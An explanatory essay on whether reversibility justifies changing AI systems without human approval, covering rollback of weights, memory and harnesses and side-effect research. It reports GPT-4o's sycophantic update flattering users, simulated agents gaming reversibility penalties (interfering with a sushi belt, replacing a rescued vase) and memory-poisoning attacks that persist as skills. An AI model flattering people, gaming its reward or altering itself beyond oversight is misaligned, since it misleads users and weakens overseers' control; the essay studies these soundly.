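# Reversibility as a criterion for changing AI systems without approval

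## Why a change that can be undone might not need approval

The behaviour of AI systems keeps changing after release as developers retrain models, engineers rewrite their instructions, and automated processes edit their stored notes. Organisations commonly require an authorised person to approve each change before it goes live. An alternative is to judge changes by reversibility, so that nobody needs to approve a change in advance if the operator can restore the earlier version.

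Suppose a company hosts 300 customer-service agents, which are language models that talk to customers and use software tools to act for them. Every night a program reads the day's conversations, finds where an agent failed and rewrites that agent's instructions. A second program scores the new instructions on test conversations, and if the score is high enough, they go live by morning. No employee reads the edits. The company keeps the old instructions, and an operator can restore them with one command.

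The company is invented, but some real systems resemble it. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a support agent whose prompts (its standing instructions) evolve in a cycle that typically runs weekly. A program generates candidate prompts, scores them, recombines and mutates the best, and releases the result in stages after automated checks. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) reports on a platform that lets edits to prompts, tools and skills go live unattended. The closest nightly example is ClawHub's *Self-Improving Agent v3*, an add-on with only 111 downloads that rewrites an agent's own instruction files each night. The registry that hosts the add-on has flagged it as suspicious.

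Some systems go further and alter the model itself. The agent in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) works by day and edits its own weights at night, using a record of its experience and a limited number of trial runs of its own network. It gets no guidance from a stronger model, and its only outside signal is whether it completed its tasks.

Other operators keep a person involved in changes of much the same kind. *AskALCF* (2026) describes a support agent for users of a supercomputing centre, where human reviewers retain authority over every change that reaches production. Anthropic's *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* describes a scheduled agent at the software company Warp that proposes small edits to another agent's skill file, and those edits can go through ordinary code review. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lets its customers choose whether to require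 review. Its *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a feature called dreaming, in which a scheduled process revises what agents remember, either automatically or after someone has reviewed the changes.

### What changes, and how an operator undoes it

An AI system has several parts that can change, and undoing a change looks different for each.

| Part | What it is | Undoing a change, at first sight |
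|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers a model learned in training, which determine what it produces | Load a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights at one moment |
| Adapter | A small set of added weights that alters a model's behaviour without touching the rest | Detach it, or attach the previous one |
| Context | The text a model is working from in the current session | Clear the session |
| Persistent memory | Notes the system stores outside its context and reads again in later sessions | Bring back an earlier version of the notes |
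| Harness | The prompts, tools, settings and code around a model that turn it into a working agent | Write back the old text, setting or code |

Rollback means putting a saved earlier version of the system back into use. Some products already offer it for parts of a system. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories stored as ordinary files, with a log of which agent and session produced each one, and developers can roll back to an earlier version.

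Writers define the harness differently. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) includes memory and, at the limit, the agent's own source code. When considering rollback, it helps to treat memory separately, because restoring an old prompt leaves the agent's notes unchanged. Even without memory, a harness is seldom a single file. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) includes routing rules, the order of processing steps, background listeners, files and open network connections in the state that an agent may alter.

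The parts of an AI system also differ in how much of a change a person can see. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) points out that a reviewer can compare two versions of a prompt line by line. Stored memories are readable too, but a reader cannot tell how strongly they will affect later decisions. A change to the weights shows up only in behaviour. Reviewers therefore have the least information when approving changes to weights, which gives the operator a reason to rely on a checkpoint instead, but also a reason to worry about effects nobody has seen.

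### The argument for the criterion

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) explicitly distinguishes whether an action can be undone, which is a property of the action, from whether someone must approve it, which is a choice about how to design oversight. Anyone who wants to conclude that an action needs no approval because it can be undone therefore needs an argument.

Amazon founder Jeff Bezos makes a well-known business version of this argument in his shareholder letter *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?* He calls reversible decisions "two-way doors" and recommends a light process for them. He adds that most decisions should be made with about 70% of the information one would like, since waiting for 90% usually means being slow. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies the idea to automated systems. It lists five properties that determine how far to automate an action, and ranks reversibility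 first because it "converts an error into a cost".

Three practical considerations support the slogan, and the most obvious is time. Wang and colleagues report that at LinkedIn, revising a prompt by hand for one line of business can take weeks, while an automated cycle takes hours to days. At the invented company, reviewing each night's edits at ten minutes apiece would take fifty hours. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds that when a decision must be made faster than a competent person can review it, people can't approve each action and can only choose whether to automate at all.

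LinkedIn's results suggest that faster revision can improve an AI system. In a two-week randomised trial on live traffic, the share of question-and-answer users who solved their problem without human help rose by 9.0 percentage points, and the accuracy of request routing rose by 30.6 points. But the trial tested evolved prompts, a new way of retrieving documents and continuous automated evaluation together against an older hand-built agent. It therefore cannot show how much of the gain came from quicker changes, or how much would have remained if a person had approved each one.

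Another argument is that trial and error teaches more than review does. A typical example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the tests before release looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Wider use exposed the fault within days. Review can also miss ordinary software errors. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug in the company's coding agent that got past several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and the staff's own daily use.

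However, the GPT-4o case supports the claim less than it seems to. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company discounted their warning and released the model because its quantitative results were good. OpenAI's remedy was to give such judgements more weight and to approve model behaviour explicitly at each launch.

Finally, approval delays every change, good or bad, whereas rollback takes effort only when a change turns out badly. If most changes are improvements and the bad ones are easy to undo, requiring approval each time looks wasteful. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent built on roughly this reasoning. Another agent proposes edits to the research agent's working files, and an automated gate accepts an edit if performance on two sets of tasks falls by no more than 0.03 and the cost stays within one and a half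 times the current version's. The paper calls every such self-modification "auditable and reversible". Even so, the gate holds any edit that appears to improve performance by more than 0.3 for a person to review, presumably because such a large jump may indicate a fault in the test.

The argument's own advocates qualify it in two ways. Bezos recommended a lighter process for decisions that a person still makes, on the condition that the organisation is good at recognising and correcting bad decisions quickly. A manager who has made a doubtful choice also tends to remember it and watch the outcome, but nobody does this for 300 edits made overnight. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats exposure to adversaries as a separate test, which includes whether an action touches training data, model weights or the verifier (the test, program or AI judge that decides whether a change is good enough). Many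 changes to an AI system do, so reversibility alone would not determine whether they need approval, even though the paper ranks it first.

### Four premises

The argument works only if four things are true:

- The operator can restore the earlier state.
- Restoring it removes the fault.
- Little harm happens in the meantime.
- Someone notices in time and is able to act.

Any one of them can fail while the other three hold.

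Restoring the earlier state is harder than it looks in the table above. Suppose an agent raises a time limit in its settings from 30 seconds to 60. The new settings contain only the 60, so undoing the change later requires a record of the old value. It also requires a record of whether the setting existed before, because if it didn't, the right undo is to delete it. Sah and colleagues gave a language model 600 tasks that called for a modification to a harness, and had it write the undo procedure along with the change. The modification worked in 478 cases, but in 197 of those, about 41%, the undo failed to restore an equivalent state across a range of starting conditions. A purpose-built solver with privileged information and a richer set of undo operations recovered 191 of the 197. The model had one attempt at each task and no examples, so the failure rate is weak evidence about a platform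 that saves a complete copy before every change, but it is a reason not to trust an untested undo.

Perfectly reversing a change to an AI system can still leave the problem it caused. Tallam gave an agent a self-description that called for careful, qualified answers, then replaced it with one that called for quick, decisive answers. The agent went through repeated interactions that rewarded speed and confidence, and stored memories of them. Tallam then restored the original self-description but left the memories alone. The agent's decisiveness score was 2.0 under the original text, 7.0 under the replacement and 5.4 after the reversal, so about two-thirds of the shift remained, (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68. Checking the file would not have revealed this, because it contained the approved wording again. The test used only five tasks, one family of models and an AI judge, so it shows that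 the effect can occur, but not how often.

The same paper contains a formula that comes close to stating the criterion in mathematical form. It scores how much oversight each layer of an agent demands:

g = μ × c × (1 − r) / (o + ε)

Here μ is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects later behaviour, r is how reversible it is and o is how easily people can observe it, all on a scale up to 1; ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If r equals 1, g is zero whatever the values of μ and c. Tallam's illustrative values give the self-description a reversibility of 0.95 and the lowest score of any layer, 0.02, compared with 0.61 for memory. Yet in the experiment, reversing the self-description failed to restore behaviour. A layer's score doesn't include effects that have already passed into another layer, which Tallam calls the ratchet problem. The invented platform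 has the same weakness if its agents keep notes, because its one-command rollback covers only the instructions.

Rolling back a change may not undo the effects it has already had. *L3M* (2026), which presents a harness for agents that extend themselves, places "agent-reversible" between "reversible" and "irreversible", for cases where the harness can restore the agent itself but people or systems outside may already have been affected. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o fits that description. The company brought back the earlier model, but people had already acted on the withdrawn model's advice or taken comfort from it, and OpenAI acknowledged that many now use ChatGPT for deeply personal questions.

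Detection and response take time even at companies that watch closely. OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night as a stopgap and began a full rollback on Monday, which took around 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. Anthropic was slower with three changes to its coding agent in March and April 2026. A lower default for how long the model reasons stayed in place for 34 days. The bug that had passed review, which made the agent keep discarding its earlier reasoning, lasted 15 days, and an instruction to keep answers short lasted four days.

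Users complained about the lower default soon after it arrived, but Anthropic tried making the setting more visible before reversing the change. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug's symptoms from the engineers, who took over a week to find the root cause. The three changes also reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline that was hard to distinguish from normal complaints. A platform that edits every agent nightly would make that problem worse. After 34 days, each agent could have 34 later edits on top of the faulty one, and the operator would have to work out which to undo.

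### When a developer wants a change to be irreversible

But developers want one class of changes to be irreversible. Suppose a developer uses further training, in a procedure called unlearning, to remove a model's ability to give real help with making a biological weapon. If a small amount of later training brings the ability back, the removal has failed, however well the model did on tests in between.

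A checkpoint saved before unlearning protects the developer if the procedure damages the model's other abilities, but it also preserves the dangerous ability for anyone who obtains the copy. An automatic rollback after an unrelated complaint would return that ability to the deployed model. Persistent memory raises the same problem on a smaller scale, and Anthropic gives developers separate operations for restoring an earlier version of a memory and for redacting content from its history. Redaction is useful because the content can't be restored afterward. Keeping every old version therefore works well for repairs and improvements, but poorly when the old version is itself the hazard.

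## Deciding what must return to its earlier state

Before anyone can test whether a change is reversible, someone has to decide what must come back. There are at least four candidates:

- The same stored state: every file, setting and weight matches the saved copy.
- The same behaviour: the system gives equivalent results on a chosen set of tests.
- The same options: people can still do whatever they could have done without the change.
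- The same world: nothing anywhere is different.

Suppose that, at the invented company with 300 agents, an overnight edit to one agent's instructions wrongly states that customers can cancel a hotel booking free of charge until the day they arrive. The real deadline is seven days before arrival. By noon the agent has repeated the error to forty customers, and an engineer restores the old instructions. The file now matches the saved copy exactly, so the stored state has returned, and the agent probably answers the test questions as it did before. But no command can undo the fact that forty customers were given false information and some of them have missed the real deadline.

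Asking what options the customers still have is more useful here, because the answer depends on what the company does next. If the company honours the agent's promise, the customers can still cancel for free and have lost very little. If it refuses, they have lost a choice they had the day before.

Restoring part of an agent's stored state can also leave its behaviour changed. Tallam's agent kept most of its new decisiveness after its self-description was restored to the approved text, because its memories had changed too. Conversely, Sah and colleagues check a restored harness against a declared list of effects instead of comparing bytes, so a different file timestamp doesn't count as a failure.

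*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's "epistemic state", meaning its context and the information it has gathered, from the state of the world. According to the paper, the epistemic state can always be rolled back by truncating the context, but the state of the world can only partly be restored. This works for a single session, but less well for an agent that has written notes for later sessions or passed information to another system.

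Most changes affect several things at once, and some of them are harder to restore than others. *L3M* rates a tool by the least reversible kind of effect it can have. By that standard, the cancellation edit is only as reversible as what the agent told customers, even if the engineer can easily restore the file.

A workable definition of reversibility has to allow some difference between the world before a change and the world after it is undone. Even a perfect rollback leaves a log entry and uses some electricity, so no change would be reversible if everything had to return to its earlier state. The difficulty is deciding how much difference to allow.

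### Armstrong's bucket of water

In *Reversible changes*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2019) argued that nobody can decide what must return to its earlier state without knowing what people care about. In his thought experiment, a robot has to reach a destination across a shallow pool. A bucket at the front of the pool holds water with a slightly different balance of salts. The robot's fastest route is to run through the pool, kicking the bucket into it on the way. On his view, whether this is reversible depends on whether people care about the difference in salts.

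If people care only about the rough quantity of water, the kick is perfectly reversible, because the robot can dip the bucket back into the pool. If they care about the exact balance of salts, perhaps because someone prepared the water for an industrial process, reversing the kick takes a lot of hard work. If they care about the exact molecules, nobody can reverse it. Armstrong's example is a person who has kept the water from a beloved late husband's last bath. Whether the same kick is reversible therefore depends on what people value in the water.

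The robot can't solve the problem by always avoiding the bucket. Almost any action does large and permanent damage according to some possible set of values, so a robot that avoided all such actions would do nothing. Armstrong concludes that the robot must be able to kick the bucket when nobody cares about the contents and kicking it is useful, and that both conditions are human judgements.

Armstrong's post mentions *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), which proposes penalising an agent for changing how well it could pursue various other goals. Alex Turner, who developed that method, replied in the comments that Armstrong had misunderstood its purpose. Turner wanted to stop an agent from catastrophically taking power away from people, so that they could still get the agent to do what they want. He argued that the agent need not work out what people would regard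 as a minimal impact to achieve this, and that literal reversibility hardly matters. His agent would walk round the bucket, because kicking it would disturb the agent's ability to pursue most goals.

Turner had some evidence that a method of this kind can work without information about human values. His thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that agents in small simulated worlds behaved cautiously and still did their tasks even when their auxiliary goals were random. One explanation, given in *Conservative Agency*, is that an agent able to pursue arbitrary objectives can often still pursue the correct one. But Armstrong answered that walking around the bucket isn't always acceptable, because sometimes the robot needs to kick it or do something similar.

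Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher working on the same problem, thought the talk of molecules was a distraction. She restated the objection more generally, saying that a measure with no information about human values can't distinguish a bucket that matters to someone from one that doesn't. Armstrong called this an excellent summary. Turner also found it cogent, but he saw a deeper disagreement about what such a measure needs to achieve.

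Krakovna then suggested two ways to supply the missing information. A designer can adjust the weight of the penalty relative to the task, so that a robot going to put out a fire would still kick the bucket. The designer can also weight some outcomes more than others, perhaps by inferring what people value from how they arrange their surroundings. Armstrong agreed with both suggestions. He claimed only that these methods need some information about human preferences, and he accepted that people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact.

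Another commenter, michaelcohen, proposed that replacement cost could help make this distinction. Replacing an expensive salt mixture uses up resources that would help with many goals, so Turner's method might penalise spilling it more than spilling ordinary pool water, without anyone telling the agent which was which. This could protect the industrial water, but probably not the bath water, which almost everyone would consider cheap to replace even though one person considers it irreplaceable.

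Turner's reply therefore answers Armstrong only for catastrophic risks. A method for preventing a loss of human control doesn't need to account for the bath water, but a company deciding which changes need approval does, because a change may matter a lot to a few customers and not at all to the rest. Krakovna's reply accepts Armstrong's conclusion and makes it more manageable. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she said that a useful measure containing no human values was probably impossible, although she wasn't sure how much she liked the bucket example.

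The same problem can arise with an AI system's persistent memory. Suppose an edit makes a support agent condense its notes on each customer and discard the originals. If the company needs only the gist, the agent can rebuild the notes from its conversation logs. If a lawyer needs the exact wording of a complaint, someone may have to search the logs by hand. If a regulator requires the original notes, nobody can restore them.

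### Measuring lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give a mathematical version of the idea that a reversible action should leave the same options open. They compare the states of the world that an agent can still reach with those it could have reached from a baseline, such as the situation if it had done nothing. The penalty is

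d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state and S is the set of all possible states. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to a state x, from 0 if it can't get there to 1 if it is already there. For each x in S, the formula finds how much harder x is to reach from s than from s′, then averages these losses over all the states. States that have become easier to reach don't offset the losses.

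Suppose an agent can delete two customer records, A and B, and nobody keeps a backup. There are four possible states. For simplicity, R is 1 if the agent can reach a state in any number of steps and 0 if it can't.

| Current situation | Both exist | Only A | Only B | Neither | Relative reachability penalty | Penalty for losing the starting state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent does nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
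| Agent deletes A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 1 |
| Agent deletes both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1 |

A penalty based only on whether the agent can return to the starting state reaches its maximum after one record is permanently deleted, whereas a relative reachability penalty increases with each record lost.

The measure can also reflect how long a return takes. R can be set to γ^N, where N is the smallest number of steps needed to return and γ is a number slightly below 1. Suppose γ is 0.99 and a backup can restore a single deleted record in ten steps. Deleting the record lowers R for the state in which it exists from 1 to 0.99^10, or about 0.90. The average loss over the two possible states, in which the record exists or doesn't, is about 0.05, compared with 0.5 if there is no backup.

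Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact calculation is practical only in very small simulated worlds, because it compares every pair of states. The basic formula also weights all states equally. They suggest weighting states by how much people value them, which would account for the difference between Armstrong's buckets, but someone has to supply the weights. The formula also counts the agent's options, so a company that wants to protect its customers' options would have to measure what the customers can still do, which may be very different.

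### Two bad incentives

Simply rewarding an agent for being able to return to its starting state creates two bad incentives, according to Krakovna (2018) in *AI Safety*. The agent may try to prevent other people's irreversible acts, such as eating food. It may also stop avoiding irreversible acts of its own once it has committed one, which she calls the "what the hell effect". For example, an agent that has broken eggs for an omelette can no longer return to its starting state, so this reward gives it no further reason to avoid setting fire to the kitchen.

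Krakovna tested the incentive to interfere in a simulated sushi restaurant. A dish moves along a conveyor belt, and a hungry person eats it if it reaches the end. The agent can reach its own goal just as quickly without touching the dish, but Krakovna reported that an agent with a reversibility penalty took it off the belt anyway. In a later version of the experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, the simple reversibility penalty no longer caused interference, but only because the moving belt made the starting state unreachable whatever the agent did. Relative reachability did cause interference when the researchers measured it from the starting state.

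Researchers can remove this incentive by changing the baseline to what would have happened had the agent done nothing. The person eats the sushi in that baseline, so the agent gains nothing by intervening. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) define an agent as having an interference incentive if, when it has no task, it can do better by departing from its default behaviour than by following it. They prove that such a baseline removes the incentive when each action has only one possible outcome. Krakovna told AXRP that she had no satisfactory solution for chance events, such as a person who walks in and eats the sushi one time in ten.

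Changing the baseline doesn't remove the what-the-hell effect. In another simulation, a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. On both routes the agent ends up on the far side of the box and can't restore the exact starting position, so the simple penalty is equally high. With that penalty, the agent pushed the box into the corner under all three baselines that Krakovna and colleagues tried. With relative reachability, it took the longer route, because a box in the corner puts more states out of reach.

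If designers rewarded a program that edits AI agents for keeping yesterday's state recoverable, the program could gain an incentive to stop staff from deleting old customer data. If one edit in a nightly batch was already irreversible, the program would also lose no reward by making the others irreversible, unless the designers scored each edit separately.

The choice of baseline also causes problems. In a third simulation, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so some versions of the penalty led the agent to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues first fixed this by comparing each state with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. In 2020 they showed that this was a mistake, because the baseline then includes the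 effects of the agent's earlier actions. For example, if an agent opens the front door to go shopping, the baseline becomes a house with its door open. When the wind knocks over a vase inside, the breakage counts as normal, so the agent has no reason to close the door. They now recommend comparing each state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the beginning.

An operator who compares each night's edit only with the previous night's version can miss a lasting fault, because a fault that arrives on Monday is part of the baseline by Tuesday. Restoring Sunday's saved copy would remove the fault, but it would also erase any good changes made since, such as a colleague's correction to a telephone number in the agent's notes. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five Reversibility Classes. In the paper's tests with files, restoring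 a complete snapshot wiped out another person's later work. The better target is the state the system would be in now if the faulty change had never happened, with the corrected number still there.

### Reversibility as the cost of returning

*Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), an essay about strategy in the effective altruism movement, treats reversibility as a matter of degree. It defines the reversibility of leaving state A for state B as one divided by the direct cost of getting back to A. Dyeing a white cloth black has low reversibility because making it white again takes much more work than dyeing it. If returning is impossible, the cost is infinite and reversibility is zero.

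According to the essay, reversibility matters most when people are unsure how good a decision is and expect to learn more. They don't need a way back if they already know how good it is, and they will have no reason to use one if they never find out. A company that can restore any agent in a minute therefore gains little from that ability if it cannot detect a bad edit.

Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, call an action reversible within budget k if the agent can return to its earlier state at a cost of at most k. When actions have uncertain outcomes, there are two costs to consider: the cost of the cheapest route back that might succeed, and the highest cost the agent could face under a plan that is certain to succeed.

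Canonaco and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent for which every action costs 1, except returning a shipped item, which costs 10. Adding an item to the cart costs at most 1 to undo. Undoing an order costs more. If the item hasn't shipped, the agent cancels the order, searches for the item again and puts it back in the cart, for a total of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If it has shipped, returning it brings the total to 10 + 1 + 1 = 12. Both totals assume the item is still available. It could become unavailable each time the agent tries to put it back in the cart, forcing another search, so the worst-case cost has no limit. They suggest that an agent may need a person's approval for actions with no acceptable worst-case limit.

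In tests on 1,871 actions from standard planning problems, the method found a possible way back for 900, but could put a ceiling on the worst-case cost for only 383. For another 506, the agent was sure to return eventually, assuming every possible outcome occurs sooner or later, but the plans the method found had no ceiling on cost. An agent can therefore know that a way back exists without knowing how much it could cost. These figures can't be used to estimate how common unlimited costs are, because all but two of the 506 actions came from a single planning problem and the method left 813 actions unclassified.

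No budget is large enough to restore the earlier state if the necessary information is lost, for example when a new time limit overwrites an old one that nobody recorded.

The time a reversal takes also matters. *Learning to Undo* (2025) estimates reversibility as the probability that a learning agent returns to an earlier state within K steps. The method scores an action 1 if the agent returns in time and 0 if it doesn't, and keeps a running average. An operator could do the same with rollback drills. If 19 of 20 attempts succeeded within an hour, the estimate for a one-hour deadline would be 0.95. Drills would also avoid a weakness of the method, which gives an action a low score if the agent could easily return but seldom has a reason to.

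How much a restoration costs and how long it takes depend on who does it. An engineer with the right access might do it in a minute, while a manager who has to ask another department might wait a day. Waghmare and Sufi count a restoration as exact only if whoever is responsible already has the authority to write the old state back without another person's help. There must also be a full record of that state, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed version. The cancellation edit fails this last requirement. It also fails the authority requirement, because the engineer can restore the instructions but probably can't waive a hotel's fee.

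### A working definition

A usable definition has to include all of these things:

A change is reversible if a named person can bring a set of things close enough to the condition they would be in without the change, by a deadline and within a cost limit. The set of things, the allowed difference, the deadline and the cost limit must all be stated.

The invented company might fill in the details like this:

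| Term | The company's choice |
|---|---|
| State | The agent's instructions, its persistent notes, and what customers can still do about their bookings |
| Tolerated difference | Identical instructions; identical notes, apart from timestamps and anything staff have added since; no customer has lost money or a choice |
| Person | The engineer on call, using access they already have |
| Deadline | 24 hours after the change goes live |
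| Cost | Two hours of the engineer's time, in the worst case |

The deadline runs from when the change goes live, so it includes the time it takes to notice a fault. If it ran from the decision to roll back, a change whose fault went unnoticed for a month would still count as quickly reversible. The company also has to keep Armstrong's bucket in mind when it chooses the state and the tolerated difference, so it has to ask people who know what customers rely on as well as the engineers who know what the backup contains.

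Under these terms, an edit that shortens the agent's greeting is reversible, because the engineer can restore the old wording in minutes and the customers who saw the short version have lost nothing. The cancellation edit isn't reversible, even though one command restores the file, because the engineer can't give customers back the free cancellation they missed. It could become reversible if the company let the engineer pay those customers' cancellation fees, raised the cost limit to cover the largest possible bill, and could find the affected customers within the day.

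## Saving and restoring weights, context, memory and code

The invented company's definition requires the on-call engineer to restore an agent's instructions and notes within 24 hours. Whether the engineer can do this depends largely on what the company saved before the change. The backup has to cover everything the change altered, which is often more than the file someone meant to edit.

### Weights and adapters

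Weights are the easiest part to restore exactly because they are a fixed set of numbers in a file. To restore them, the operator loads the checkpoint saved before training or, as on Wang and Qi's platform, reattaches the previous adapter.

The usual mistake is to continue training from the only checkpoint and save the result over it, which destroys the original weights. An engineer can try to remove the new behaviour by unlearning, but this produces a third set of weights rather than the original.

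Keeping the old adapter isn't always enough to restore the earlier system, because an adapter fits only one model. If a company has since moved to a newer model, attaching the old adapter creates a combination that nobody has tested. A company that rents its model from a provider may have no copy of the weights, and can return to an earlier version only while the provider still offers it.

The same weights can behave differently if the software around them changes. Wang and Qi found that their company's gateway, which passes requests on to the model provider, was dropping the part of a request that asked for a fixed output format and raised no error. An operator who checked only the weights would not find such a fault, so it makes sense to save the model version, adapter, request settings and serving software version together.

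### Clearing the context

Software can return a session to an earlier point by removing all the text after it. *Revisable by Design* calls an agent's beliefs "always rollbackable" in this way, but saved notes can bring back a mistaken belief.

Cutting an agent's context back to an earlier point restores its earlier beliefs only if the agent has written nothing elsewhere that it will read later. Suppose a support agent reads an outdated refund policy and saves a note about it. An engineer then cuts the context back to a point before the agent read the policy, which removes the mistaken belief from that session. When the agent starts a new session and loads its notes, it believes the outdated policy again.

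The claim is true if a note, being a file, counts as part of the state of the world, which the paper treats as only partly restorable. But an engineer who relies on the claim still has to find every note. The paper's experiments couldn't have exposed this problem, because each run was a single task with simulated tools, so there was no later session for an old note to influence.

Some designers keep information through a rollback on purpose. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, describe an agent that saves its surroundings and its context before each action. When an AI reviewer decides that the agent has gone wrong, the system picks an earlier point to return to. Before restoring it, the system extracts lessons from the steps it is about to discard and adds them to a separate memory:

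(s_t, h_t, M) → (s_r, h_r, M⁺)

The rollback returns the state of the surroundings (s) and the context (h) from the present step t to the earlier step r, but updates the separate memory (M) to M⁺. The updated memory helps the agent avoid repeating its mistake. Yu and colleagues report that their method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points over the alternatives they tested.

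The retained lessons can be wrong after the rollback. Suppose the agent opens a drawer, takes out a key and later gets stuck, so the system returns it to a point before it opened the drawer. It is still useful to know that the drawer contains a key, but the agent is no longer holding the key. Yu and colleagues therefore keep claims about the agent's current situation out of the memory, and they say the agent should recheck any observation that depended on an action since undone. Rolling back such an agent combines an old context with a newer memory, which is a state the agent has never been in.

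Removing a passage from the middle of a context is riskier than cutting off the end. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) tested what happens when software deletes parts of a coding agent's context. Some deletions left fragments of text behind, and the agents sometimes mistook these for damage to the code and tried to repair it. When the software deleted half of the tool output in this way, 67 of one agent's runs got stuck in loops. The number was eight when the software removed whole messages and left a notice in their place, and between two and five when it deleted nothing. An engineer who wants to remove one faulty document from a session should therefore remove the entire message containing it and note the removal in the context, or go back to a point before the agent read the document.

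### Persistent memory and the copies it produces

To restore persistent memory, an operator needs earlier versions of the notes and a record of which session wrote each one. It is harder to find everything the agent has since derived from a faulty note. In a simple example from *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), a user sends an agent a message containing a code, and the agent stores the message and later writes a summary that repeats the code. The user then deletes the message, but the agent can still read the code in its summary in a later session. The benchmark compares agents that saw a made-up secret with agents that never did, to distinguish memory from lucky guesses. Secrets survived deletion in reworded material as well as in exact copies.

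*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a study of attacks that plant false records in an agent's memory, which the agent then turns into reusable skills. Of the attacks that worked through a skill, 80% still succeeded after the original records were deleted. The survey calls such leftovers "persistent descendants". An ordinary mistake may leave fewer traces, since attackers intend the planted material to spread, but the mechanism is the same.

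An operator could avoid this search by restoring all the agent's notes from before the change, provided the backup includes the summaries and skills too. But this also erases every good note written since. Removing only the bad material is difficult, as *MemSecBench* (2026) found when it planted malicious memories in 24 combinations of memory system, harness and model. Where the planting worked, only 56.1% of repairs removed the malicious memory and left the harmless ones intact. The more common failure was removing the malicious memory but damaging harmless ones.

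Agents also store things that few people would think of as memory, including task lists, permissions, login credentials, records shared between agents, and triggers that determine when an agent acts unprompted (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026, *Always-On Agents*). Suppose the invented company's agent notes that a customer can cancel for free and schedules a refund for Tuesday. If the engineer restores an earlier version of the notes on Monday, the refund still goes out because the schedule is in a different system.

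Messages to other agents cause a similar problem. If the support agent has told a billing agent about the free cancellation, restoring the support agent doesn't change the billing agent's notes. The operator needs a log of who received what, and has to check each recipient for notes based on the message. The recipients may also have passed it on.

Ding and colleagues suggest labeling every stored record with its source and the decisions it influenced. An operator who later finds a bad record could then trace its effects instead of searching for them. Few systems come close to this. Only 27 of the 435 works that the survey classified offer any kind of rollback, and that count combines restoring an agent's notes, unwinding a half-finished task and reversing effects outside the agent.

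### Settings, tools and code

For an agent's settings and code, the safest course is to record the old value of everything a change touches. The time limit that an agent raises from 30 seconds to 60, an example from Sah and colleagues, shows why. A correct undo writes back the recorded value, or deletes the setting if it didn't exist before. An agent might instead write a shorter undo that simply sets the limit to 30. This works on the agent's own settings on the day it makes the change, but can fail elsewhere:

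| Time limit before the change | After the change | Undo that always writes 30 | Undo that uses the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 30, correct | 30, correct |
| 45 | 60 | 30, wrong | 45, correct |
| No such setting | 60 | 30, wrong | No such setting, correct |

A company with 300 agents could easily have all three situations at once. Sah and colleagues therefore tested each undo from many starting conditions. An undo had to succeed in all ten conditions that its author could get feedback on. It also had to succeed in at least 19 out of 20 conditions in each of two further sets. One set contained deliberately unfamiliar conditions, such as settings nested in an unexpected place.

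Their language model had no trouble with simple settings like the time limit. Its failures were concentrated in other parts of the harness:

| Part of the harness | Changes that worked | Undo failed |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | 96 | 0 |
| Event listeners (code that runs when something happens) | 100 | 9 |
| Several parts at once | 60 | 31 |
| Tools | 85 | 47 |
| Files and connections | 61 | 35 |
| Processing steps | 76 | 75 |

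Processing steps are hard to restore because their order matters. If an agent inserts a rate limiter at the front of a chain of steps, the undo must remove it and leave every other step in its former position. When a change affects several parts, the operations usually have to be undone in reverse order. For example, if an agent creates a log file and then adds a listener that writes to it, deleting the file first leaves the listener with nowhere to write.

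In most of the 197 failures, the more basic problem was that the model had no way to express the correct undo. The original undo language could restore only settings, prompts, tools and routing rules, so even a purpose-built solver that knew the starting conditions could undo only 48 of the 197 changes. After Sah and colleagues added operations for processing steps, listeners, files and connections, and for reversing several operations in sequence, the solver could undo 191. They attribute the other six to shortcomings in the solver, so those changes may be reversible too.

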